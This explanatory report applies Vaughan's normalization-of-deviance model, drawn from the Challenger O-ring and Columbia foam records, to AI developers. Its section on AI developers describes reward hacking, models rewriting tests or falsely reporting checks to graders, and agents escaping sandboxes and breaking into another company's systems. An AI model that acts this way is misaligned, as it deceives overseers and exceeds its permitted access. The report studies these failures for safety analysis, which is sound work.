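# Normalization of deviance in engineering disasters as a model for tolerating AI misbehavior

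## What normalization of deviance means

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people in an organization come to accept departures from their own standards, usually because earlier departures did not end in disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals called O-rings and burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at the contractor that built the boosters had known for years that flights were damaging those seals. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the official investigators used Vaughan's concept to explain that accident too.

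Writers have since applied the idea to medicine, private aviation and computer security. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) extend it to companies that build AI systems, which they believe are prone to the same drift. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how strictly one defines the phrase, and people's definitions vary.

An everyday case shows the strict use of the term. Suppose a car's handbook says to take the car to a garage if the brakes ever grind. One morning they grind faintly, but the driver is late for work and drives on, and the car stops as it should. Within a week she thinks of the faint grinding as the car's normal sound. When it gets louder, she compares it with last week's noise, finds it only a little worse, and drives on again. Each morning she decides only that the noise is close enough to yesterday's, without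 ever deciding to drive with failing brakes or learning why they grind.

Three terms help apply the car example to an organization. An anomaly is observed behavior that a system's design or written standard did not allow or predict. A disposition is the recorded decision to fix an anomaly, stop, investigate, or accept it and continue. The baseline is the standard people use to judge a new anomaly. The driver's baseline moved from the handbook to last week's noise.

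Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, uses "normalized" for official decisions in which staff first read information as a signal of potential danger and then, after considering it, reinterpret it as acceptable. Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, uses the term more loosely, for flagrant violations of procedure that become normal although everyone involved knows better. His description fits many workplaces, but Vaughan found nearly the opposite. The people in her study did not know better, and they broke few, if any, procedural rules. They departed from a technical standard, the expectation that the joint would seal without damage, by following the agency's own rules for reviewing and approving departures.

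### The five-step cycle

Working through the archives, Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, found that the engineers and managers in charge of the boosters had gone through the same five-step sequence launch after launch:

1. Engineers find something on the returned boosters that the design did not predict, a signal of potential danger.
2. They acknowledge the danger in an official act.
3. They review the evidence, with measurements, tests and calculations.
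4. They officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

Nothing in this list is improper. NASA had stated in a 1981 document that the shuttle would always carry some residual risk, and that engineers had to judge before each flight whether that risk was acceptable. The problem is how each round affects the next. According to Vaughan, the first decision to accept the damage set a quantitative engineering standard, which became a precedent after a successful flight. At the next anomaly, reviewers compared the new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original standard, which allowed none.

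In a hypothetical case, inspectors find 1.0 millimeter of wear on a part that should show none, analyze it and accept it. In each of the next four rounds, they find and accept 0.3 millimeters more than in the round before. After five rounds they have accepted 2.2 millimeters of wear, though each review after the first considered an increase of only 0.3. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the experience base formed by past anomalies to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger ones. The report also describes how engineers, once they had classed the first incident as tolerable, took later incidents as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted.

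Vaughan attributes the failure to notice the drift partly to the form in which warnings arrived. Some signals were mixed, as when damage on one flight was followed by a repair and then several clean flights that seemed to confirm the repair. Some were weak because they came from conditions that looked unlikely to recur. Others became routine, so frequent that engineers took them as a sign that they understood the problem. Each decision looked correct and unremarkable on its own. Seeing the accumulated change required comparing the whole series of decisions, and nobody was assigned to do that.

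The same five steps also describe ordinary learning. New machines surprise their designers, and engineers could not fly anything without revising some of their expectations. If they find out why a part wears, show that the wear stops at a safe depth and openly change the specification, they have followed almost the same steps and done their work well. A changed standard is therefore not enough to distinguish normalization of deviance from good engineering.

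### Two rival explanations

Organizations also continue in the face of warnings for other reasons, and these leave different traces in the record.

One is deliberate risk-taking. Barkett and colleagues use an established label for it, the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision makers know the danger, weigh it against the consequences of stopping, and choose to go on. Vaughan started from this view. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Presidential Commission's report on the accident made it look as though "amoral, calculating managers" had acted recklessly. If this explanation is right, the record should contain broken rules, managers repeatedly overriding engineers, concealment, and at least some memos or testimony in which someone weighs the known danger against the schedule.

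Vaughan looked for those traces by comparing the three most controversial alleged rule violations with NASA's written procedures, and found that all three actions followed them. Commission members had been angry, for example, that a manager kept "waiving" a formal constraint on launches. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that the agency had allowed an exception to a rule after an extra review. She also found that the contractor's engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had themselves recommended accepting the risk on earlier flights. She dropped her hypothesis and concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct.

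The absence of incriminating documents is weaker evidence than their presence would be, because people who gamble knowingly have reason not to write it down. But Vaughan also drew on transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators and on long interviews of her own. In her article on firefighting, she points out that managers who thought the morning was too cold to launch safely could have used that day's afternoon launch window, when forecasters expected 40 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted her interpretation. It rejected the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because someone playing that game knows they may be about to die.

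Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, raised a different objection, telling Vaughan that she made the participants sound like puppets. His complaint has some force, because an account based on culture and structure can leave little room for individuals to have acted differently. The board's answer was that individuals remain accountable, but that replacing them would not fix the organization.

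Evidence of production pressure, meaning pressure from schedule, cost or competitors to keep going, fits both deliberate wrongdoing and normalization of deviance. A calculating manager gives in to the pressure knowingly. In Vaughan's account, it was simply part of the job, and it determined which problems seemed serious enough to delay a flight.

The other rival explanation is that information failed to reach the decision makers. The Presidential Commission relied on this one too. It found that top administrators had not grasped how serious the O-ring problem was, and it called that a communication failure. After such a failure, investigators would find warnings that stopped with a particular person, higher-level briefing papers that don't mention the anomaly, and senior people who can honestly say they had never heard of it. The remedy would be better reporting rules or more forthcoming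 managers, and the Commission recommended changes of that kind.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring damage and its history, and that what mattered was how they defined the risk. But she attributes part of the problem to "structural secrecy", in which division of labor and hierarchy obscure a problem's seriousness from the people responsible for oversight, without anyone hiding it. The formal review before each flight had four levels. At the lowest, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, Vaughan found, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had gone. Top officials did hear about the anomaly, but by then it had already been classified as acceptable.

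If deviance was normalized, the anomaly should therefore appear in official papers at every level, along with reasons for accepting it and the signatures of engineers as well as managers. The standard should also be looser in later papers than in earlier ones, with no record of a decision to loosen it. Real cases may well be mixed, since a company can normalize one problem, conceal another and gamble on a third.

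### A working test

The four questions below are a working test for sorting such cases. They were condensed for this report from Vaughan and the Columbia board, neither of whom published them in this form.

1. **Was there a written standard?** It may be a design specification, a rule or a threshold, so long as someone set it down before the anomaly appeared. Without one, people may only be finding out how a new thing behaves. Barkett and colleagues note that where a technology has no mature standard, industry practice becomes the baseline, and drift is then hard to detect at all.
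2. **Did a known signal depart from that standard?** The people who decided to continue must have known of it. If they did not, the case points to a failure of information.
3. **Did they accept it because no harm had followed, and not because they understood its cause?** On both shuttles, in the judgment of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers understood what was happening but never why.
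4. **Did they judge the next signal by the new baseline?** An exception that people compare with the original rule the next time remains an exception.

A case counts as normalization of deviance only if the answer to all four questions is yes. It does not have to end in an accident, because the process is the same whether or not one happens.

Motive will often be the hard part to establish. NASA's engineers did not rely on luck alone, since they had calculations and believed that a second O-ring would back up the first if it failed. Such an analysis estimates how much damage a part can survive but does not explain the damage, so under the test it does not count as understanding the cause. Reasonable people could draw that line elsewhere, and some verdicts would change.

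### What an AI developer does

"AI developer" here means a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that builds large general-purpose models. The behavior of these models comes mostly from training rather than from code written line by line. The developer's written standards are therefore usually instructions and rules about conduct, such as obeying the user within limits, not cheating, and not touching systems outside the task. They seldom resemble an engineering drawing of a joint.

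In training, the developer first adjusts the model until it predicts text well across an enormous collection of writing. The model then attempts tasks, which a person, an automatic check or another model scores, and the training process strengthens whatever earned high scores. In testing, the developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities or bad conduct. Many current models act as agents that can run commands, write files and use websites over many steps, so testers usually place them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems.

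Internal use begins when the company's own staff start using the model, often to write code and run experiments, and it can start well before the public sees the model. Release gives customers access, sometimes only a few chosen ones at first. The developer normally publishes a system card with the release, which is a report on the tests and the risks they uncovered. Several developers also have a safety framework, a written policy on which risks require which safeguards, or a halt. A safety case is a narrower document, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stages overlap a good deal, and staff may use one version of a model to help build its successor while testers are still examining the earlier version.

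AI misbehavior means conduct by a model that its developer's instructions or rules forbid. The most familiar kind is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests may rewrite the tests, or write code that returns the expected answers without computing them. A model may also falsely tell a grader that it ran a check, or escape the sandbox it runs in. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into another company's live systems. An escape that could have caused serious harm but did not is a near miss.

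Much of this misbehavior recurs, and the way developers train models gives a reason to expect that. If the grader cannot tell an honest solution from a trick, training reinforces both equally. Developers can reduce the rate by closing a loophole or penalizing the trick, but similar misbehavior may then appear on another task or in the next model. Penalizing only the tricks the grader catches can also train models to use ones that are harder to catch.

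For a model, the anomaly is usually a rate, the share of attempts in which it cheats, and a developer can measure that rate closely without knowing what causes it. The five steps apply fairly well. Testers see a model cheat, the team records it, researchers study the transcripts, and someone with authority accepts the remaining rate for a stated use, perhaps with added monitoring. Training or release then goes ahead. The next model's testers will naturally compare its rate with the last one's, which is a fair way to measure progress, but the baseline shifts with each model unless someone also compares the result with the original rule.

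## Challenger: the record of accepted O-ring damage

Most of the evidence that NASA normalized O-ring damage is in test reports, waivers, and the charts that engineers and managers presented before each launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) gathered these papers in 1986 and questioned many of the people who wrote them. Vaughan later worked through the same files. The Commission and Vaughan agree on most of what happened but differ over what the people who signed the papers believed they were doing.

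### The joint and its original standard

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of four steel segments filled with solid fuel. Where two segments met, a rim on one (the tang) fitted into a U-shaped channel on the other (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint one behind the other to close the narrow gap between the metal surfaces. Heat-resistant putty lay between the rings and the burning fuel. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the putty toward the first ring, called the primary, and the air trapped between them would force that ring into the gap and seal it. If the primary failed, the secondary would seal the joint in the same way. Engineers called these joints field joints because crews assembled them at the launch site. Another pair of rings sealed the joint where the nozzle met the case.

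Morton Thiokol, the contractor, had adapted the joint from an Air Force rocket, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. The design had to keep hot gas from touching the rings. Under a program requirement dated June 1977, the joint also had to be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely if one part failed.

Doubts about the backup ring arose before the shuttle flew. In 1977, Thiokol's engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint bent open by as much as 0.052 inches, although the analysis had predicted that pressure would close it. Thiokol doubted that this "joint rotation" would matter much, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable." He drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed, warning that the backup ring could lose contact with the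 metal entirely. The Commission never found a reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently did not receive them. A review committee declared the motor's certification satisfactory in September 1980.

That November, NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, a category for equipment that has a backup but whose total failure could destroy the vehicle. But according to the accompanying text, it was not known whether the secondary ring would seal once pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle program, told the Commission that he would have read that text as meaning Criticality 1, the rating for a part with no backup.

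### First erosion and a change of rating

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was a serious anomaly by the original standard, but Marshall's staff did not enter it in their problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the readiness reviews for the third flight. Those reviews had four levels, which were the contractors (Level IV), the project managers at Marshall (Level III), the program office in Houston (Level II) and NASA headquarters (Level I). Because nobody signed an acceptance of this first departure from the standard, it does not fit neatly into the five-step cycle.

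Officials signed off on the next change. Tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and on 17 December they changed the rating to Criticality 1. This more serious rating meant that a leak past one ring could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. A joint without a dependable backup did not meet the fail-safe requirement, so the program needed a waiver to keep flying. Thiokol's Howard McIntosh wrote the technical justification, and L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight.

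Two program officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the sixth flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this. He explained that people in the program considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had". Glynn Lunney, then head of the program office, testified that he had expected the secondary ring to work except when the parts fit together badly. McIntosh said he thought the joint was still rated 1R. Documents at both Marshall and Thiokol still listed the old rating long afterward. The stricter rating changed very little because the people working under it still trusted the backup ring.

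### How much erosion was tolerable

Erosion returned on the tenth flight, in February 1984, in one field joint and one nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with a simulated loss of 0.095 inches had held three times the motor's pressure. The margin between the two losses was about 5 percent.

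With these figures, the working standard changed from no erosion to a permitted amount. At a Marshall review on 8 March 1984, the word "acceptable" first appeared in connection with erosion. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, took the argument to Level I later that month, and headquarters approved the eleventh flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

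Some engineers were not convinced by the argument. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal and that its plans for solving the problem were "very weak". The chief engineer of another booster contractor wrote to Mulloy that the joint seemed more likely to fail than its Air Force predecessor. Headquarters ordered a formal review of the joint but did not make it a condition of flying. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 and gave its full answer in August 1985, after eight more flights.

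Engineers knew something about the cause. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks, and the air could blow holes through the putty. At ignition, such a hole focused the hot gas on one spot of the primary ring. NASA had raised the test pressure to be sure of detecting a bad seal, and as the pressure went up, the share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. Brian Russell of Thiokol testified that engineers had realized this, and Mulloy agreed that the leak check could cause the erosion. They kept the higher pressure because they considered an undetected bad seal the greater danger.

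This complicates the third question in the working test, whether people continued without understanding the cause. NASA and Thiokol could explain why gas reached the O-ring. But the Commission concluded that neither organization fully understood how the joint sealed, and the predicted 0.090-inch limit depended on that understanding.

The Commission's staff later compared the damage on each flight with what officials had reported at the next relevant headquarters review. Twelve of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last had measurable erosion. The table gives the deepest erosion of a primary ring on each, with flights numbered in order of launch.

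| Flight | Launch | Depth (inches) and joint | Account given at Level I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nov 1981 | 0.053, field | No mention |
| 10 | Feb 1984 | 0.040, field | "acceptable" |
| 11 | Apr 1984 | 0.034, nozzle | No mention |
| 12 | Aug 1984 | 0.046, nozzle | "allowable" |
| 15 | Jan 1985 | 0.038, field | "acceptable risk" |
| 16 | Apr 1985 | 0.068, nozzle | No mention |
| 17 | Apr 1985 | 0.171, nozzle | Problem "closed" |
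| 18 | Jun 1985 | 0.023, nozzle | No mention |
| 20 | Aug 1985 | 0.064, nozzle | "within experience base" |
| 22 | Oct 1985 | 0.075, nozzle | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 | Nov 1985 | 0.039, nozzle | No anomalies |
| 24 | Jan 1986 | 0.011, nozzle | No anomalies |

The depth of O-ring erosion did not rise steadily. The worst erosion in a field joint, the type of joint that failed on *Challenger*, occurred on the first flight with any damage. The clearest trend is in how officials described the erosion. They called it acceptable, then allowable, then within experience, and by December 1985 they no longer counted it as an anomaly.

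### The cold launch and the launch constraint

The fifteenth flight took off on 24 January 1985 after an unusually cold spell, with the O-rings at an estimated 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Gas had blown past the primary ring in two field joints and left soot behind it, and for the first time heat had reached a secondary ring. Mulloy sent an urgent message ordering the next review to cover every past case of erosion. Thiokol's engineers responded with their most detailed analysis so far. They wrote that low temperature had made the leak more likely and that the next flight "could exhibit same behavior", but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

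By the time this reached Level I, on 21 February, an 18-page briefing had been cut to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The chart listed the brief exposure to hot gas and "redundancy" as reasons to accept the risk, two years after NASA had officially ruled that the joint had no dependable backup. The permitted damage now included soot past the primary ring, and the reviewers could cite the previous year's approval as precedent.

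Thiokol then measured how well the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. At 100 degrees, a ring stayed in contact with a metal surface as the surface moved away. At 75 degrees, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

In June 1985, inspectors took apart a nozzle joint from the seventeenth flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had eroded the secondary ring too. Mulloy and a Marshall committee then placed a launch constraint on all later flights. By Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the next vehicle.

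Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the six flights that followed. He testified that it required him to check whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". This test was much weaker than Marshall's definition, since a defect could recur on every flight and still pass. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued to him that if the nozzle ring had lost more rubber than the analysis allowed, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the earlier, weaker leak check had let a bad nozzle ring through, and that the field joints already had the stronger check. The explanation was plausible, but it let him keep the prediction despite the one result that had contradicted it.

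The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any readiness review briefing, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to Level II. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the problem. When Rogers later asked why, since nobody had fixed it, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old items cleared. Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called that entry a mistake, but because of it *Challenger* flew without any record of a waiver. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, had certified them as ready on 9 January and signed a further endorsement with Mulloy six days later, and neither document mentioned O-rings.

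### The night of 27 January 1986

Forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall to the low twenties overnight. That evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

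No rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, so Thiokol was asking for a new standard. That standard was hard to defend because a joint had also leaked soot on a flight at 75 degrees. Roger Boisjoly had inspected the hardware from both flights and insisted that the damage from the cold one was far worse, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA's managers asked him to. The charts left out the flights without damage, and including them would have made the effect of cold much clearer.

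The Commission reconstructed the discussion from testimony. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected to inventing a launch rule the night before a flight. He acknowledged that he might have asked whether NASA should wait until April. Kilminster, who had at first said he could not recommend launching, asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

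The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, using sketches and photographs, until they saw that they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation, which he later signed and faxed to NASA.

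Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had meanwhile been arguing with Mulloy on other grounds. He understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40 degrees, so a launch at temperatures in the twenties would break an existing limit, regardless of the new one. Mulloy replied that the 40 degrees referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was warm enough. McDonald called that reading "asinine", because so much fuel would barely cool in a few hours of even extreme cold. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

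Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about the weather affecting the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered that matter settled at his own level. Aldrich testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director, the head of the space center and the headquarters official in charge of shuttle flights. *Challenger* lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The Commission concluded that the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster had failed.

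### How Vaughan read the record

Before the accident, Vaughan had agreed to write a conference paper on secrecy in organizations, and she expected *Challenger* to make a short case study. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she then spent a year at Oxford reading about 5,000 pages of hearing transcripts and the technical appendices. Halfway through the year she gave up the misconduct hypothesis. Checking the alleged rule violations had led her back to earlier launches, and the project became a history of the whole sequence of decisions.

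Vaughan deliberately left her own interviews until late. She reasoned that after a famous accident people's memories would shift toward what they had since learned, so she first worked out what had happened from documents written at the time. She had no background in rocketry and relied on two tutors, Boisjoly and Ray, for the technology. By her account, the Commission had mostly ignored Ray, and its hearings had included too few working engineers. Both tutors had opposed the prevailing view of the joint, which may matter because it gave her every opportunity to hear the case against the managers.

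Her explanation has three parts: the culture of the work group closest to the boosters, the culture of production, and structural secrecy. The work group shared a way of reading evidence and a belief that the joint was an acceptable risk. She calls its gradual acceptance of erosion "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She did not think this could last for years by itself. She says the other two parts, both conditions outside the group, kept its culture going (quoted in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*).

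Vaughan uses "culture of production" to mean a setting in which both engineers and managers regarded trading safety against cost and schedule as a normal part of competent work. In an early example, NASA officials chose Thiokol as contractor mainly for its low cost, although its bid had ranked last of four on design, and judged its technical weaknesses easy to correct. Another example is from August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that the seals needed urgent improvement and that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

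Aldrich's testimony contains an example of structural secrecy. NASA required each project to log its flight anomalies and send them to his office. The booster project had stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so it sent no reports that might have led an outsider to question whether the damage was normal. Marshall also discussed the joint directly with headquarters that summer, and paid for new test hardware through a budget that did not pass through his office.

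### Did managers knowingly gamble?

The Commission called the launch decision flawed and severely criticized the managers. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Its account of the earlier history is closer to Vaughan's than her criticism of it might suggest. Its chapter on the joint, "An Accident Rooted in History", describes how NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. The Commission and Vaughan differ over what the managers knew. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers knew "(or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That wording leaves open whether they gambled knowingly or were sincerely wrong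 about the danger.

Parts of the record support Vaughan on the years before 1986. Mulloy demanded a full history of the damage after the cold flight, which he would have been unlikely to do if he preferred not to know. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that tests of how the ring performed in the first fraction of a second had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal conditions. By July 1985 he had changed his mind, and he wrote to Lund that flying "without fear of failure" had been a mistake. According to the copy at the Online Ethics Center, he wanted to make sure that management was "fully aware" of how serious the erosion was, which suggests he thought it might not be.

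Substantial evidence also counts against a purely innocent account. Marshall broke a reporting rule by keeping silent about the constraint, if the Commission read the rule correctly. Not everyone shared the work group's belief. Ray and his branch chief had objected since 1977, and by late 1985 Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, was telling colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had a fix. Ebeling admitted that he had not told "the right people". Boisjoly had addressed his warning to Lund six months before Lund switched sides during the break.

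That last night is the strongest evidence for Vaughan's critics. The sociologist Charles Perrow is best known for arguing, in Barkett and colleagues' summary, that catastrophic failure is built into complex, tightly connected systems. But in an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that the *Challenger* launch was an exercise of organizational power, and that Vaughan's emphasis on culture obscured this. Much of the testimony fits his argument. Boisjoly said that no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of launching, and he believed that managers were under heavy pressure to go ahead. He and Lund both said that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof, so that Thiokol had to show the flight would fail. The next morning, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, could not assure NASA that ice on the launch pad was harmless. The Commission thought NASA again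 seemed to be asking for proof of danger, though it also found Rockwell's advice ambiguous.

Hardy and Mason remembered the teleconference differently from the engineers. Hardy thought the discussion resembled many earlier ones about flight readiness, and Mason said that the "appalled" remark had made little difference to him. Both men had reason to play down the pressure, and the engineers had reason, after seven deaths, to stress how firmly they had objected.

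Hierarchy and drift probably explain different parts of the accident. Hierarchy accounts well for why four managers could set aside their engineers in half an hour, but less well for 1984 and early 1985, when engineers at the same company were writing the justifications for accepting O-ring damage. Those justifications weakened the engineers' position the night before the launch, because the engineers were asking NASA to treat as disqualifying a kind of damage they had called acceptable eleven months earlier. The record does not support the claim that managers expected a serious chance of losing the shuttle and launched anyway. It is compatible with managers being confident partly because confidence suited the schedule, though documents cannot show how much the schedule shaped their belief.

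### What one case can show

*Challenger* is unusually good evidence of how normalization happens because the accident led investigators to collect documents that organizations rarely release. It shows that a standard can loosen over several years while people hold reviews, run tests and sign forms, so bad outcomes do not require reckless people or missing procedures.

Vaughan told Davies that the principle "applies across the board", from NASA to families, but a single case chosen because it ended in disaster cannot establish that or show how often this happens. Other engineering teams have presumably accepted anomalies in much the same way and been right, but no commission has investigated them. Barkett and colleagues chose their own case studies for the quality of the records, and they concede that the cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

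Causes are also hard to separate in a single case. The tight schedule, layers of review, shared belief in the backup ring and deference to a major customer were all present at NASA at the same time, so the record cannot show whether the launch would have gone ahead if one of them had been absent.

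## Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX: what investigators found

Two later disasters help show which parts of the *Challenger* story recur. NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* and its crew of seven in 2003, and two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Vaughan's model fits the *Columbia* accident closely but the MAX crashes only in part.

### Foam loss before Columbia

*Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth. About 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and breached the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing, according to findings published by Spaceflight Now.

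The foam kept ice from forming on the tank, which held extremely cold propellant. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris from its critical zone, except for material that wore away normally under heating. The orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, had heat-resistant tiles so fragile that pressing a thumbnail lightly into some of them left a mark.

After the first shuttle flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 damaged tiles on *Columbia*. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had expected that much debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures, and that orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles.

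Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand over one of the fittings that joined the orbiter to the tank. The board found that foam had come off this ramp on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten. Under its own rules, NASA had to fix any problem it logged as an In-Flight Anomaly, or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch.

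| Launch | Foam missing (inches) | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| Jun 1983 | 19 × 12 | Logged an anomaly, closed it after repairing the tiles |
| Jan 1990 | Part of a hole up to 28 across | Logged an anomaly, closed it, made vent holes in the foam |
| Jun 1992 | 26 × 10 | Logged two anomalies, closed them for different reasons |
| Oct 1992 | 8 × 4 | Did not notice the loss |
| Mar 1994 | 3 × 1 | Did not notice the loss |
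| Oct 2002 | 12 × 5 × 4 | Assigned an "action" without logging an anomaly |
| Jan 2003 | About 20 × 10 × 6 | Lost *Columbia* |

In 1983, staff treated the foam loss as resolved once they had repaired the orbiter, and the review papers included nothing about correcting the cause. In 1992, one office closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that the same foam was "not a flight or safety issue". NASA defined an accepted risk as a real threat that it could not eliminate and thought unlikely to recur, and a non-issue as no threat to the crew or vehicle. Both definitions required people to know and understand the threat. Tests after the accident showed that they did not understand it, because the results ruled out two mechanisms that NASA had considered a prime source of foam loss.

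After a 1997 flight, inspectors counted 109 dents larger than an inch and traced most of the damage to foam from another part of the tank. Engineers modified that foam over the next nine missions, but some still came off on every flight. NASA then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the board noted was only the level seen on earlier flights.

### The October 2002 strike and the station deadline

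Three months before *Columbia*'s last launch, foam from the ramp on another shuttle's tank gouged the insulation on one of its boosters. The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended logging the foam loss as an anomaly. At a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, officials instead gave the tank's managers an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. They had never before handled a known loss from the ramp this way. The answer was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November, and NASA later moved the due date past *Columbia*'s planned return.

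Because the October strike was labeled an open action, program rules did not require reviewers to discuss it, and it did not appear in the papers for *Columbia*'s readiness review.

Managers did discuss the foam loss before the November flight. The tank project argued in its slides that foam had never caused serious damage in 112 flights, that experienced workers had applied it, and that the probability of another loss was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The board pointed out that this last argument also meant another loss was just as likely as before. Two further claims that nobody had changed the ramp's design were false. NASA's safety office put the chance of no loss from the same area at 99 percent, but its calculation left out three known losses and included the right-hand ramp, which nobody had ever seen shed foam.

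A 1 percent risk per flight gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one loss in ten flights, while the board's figure of 10 percent gives about a 65 percent chance. The record of safe landings was also weak evidence. By the end of 2002, six losses from the ramp had done no serious harm, but even if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of destroying the orbiter, all six would have passed without disaster slightly more than half the time.

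NASA had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet its deadline of 19 February 2004 for delivering Node 2, a section that would complete the core of the American part of the International Space Station. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA risked losing support from the White House and Congress. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the deadline.

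Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but employees told the board otherwise, and the board found the employees more convincing. It was cautious about the effect on particular decisions, saying that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers, including in their handling of the October strike. A long delay to the November flight would also have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their agreed 180-day limit.

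### The refused images

Analysts spotted the foam strike on film the day after *Columbia*'s launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They asked a shuttle manager to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have taken. NASA engineers or managers made three such requests in all, but program management declined to seek the images.

NASA had reacted differently in December 1988, when debris hit the shuttle *Atlantis*. Mission control asked the crew to inspect the tiles with a camera on the second day of the flight. The orbiter had lost a tile, and its commander later said that hot gas might have burned through the hull without the thick aluminum plate at that spot.

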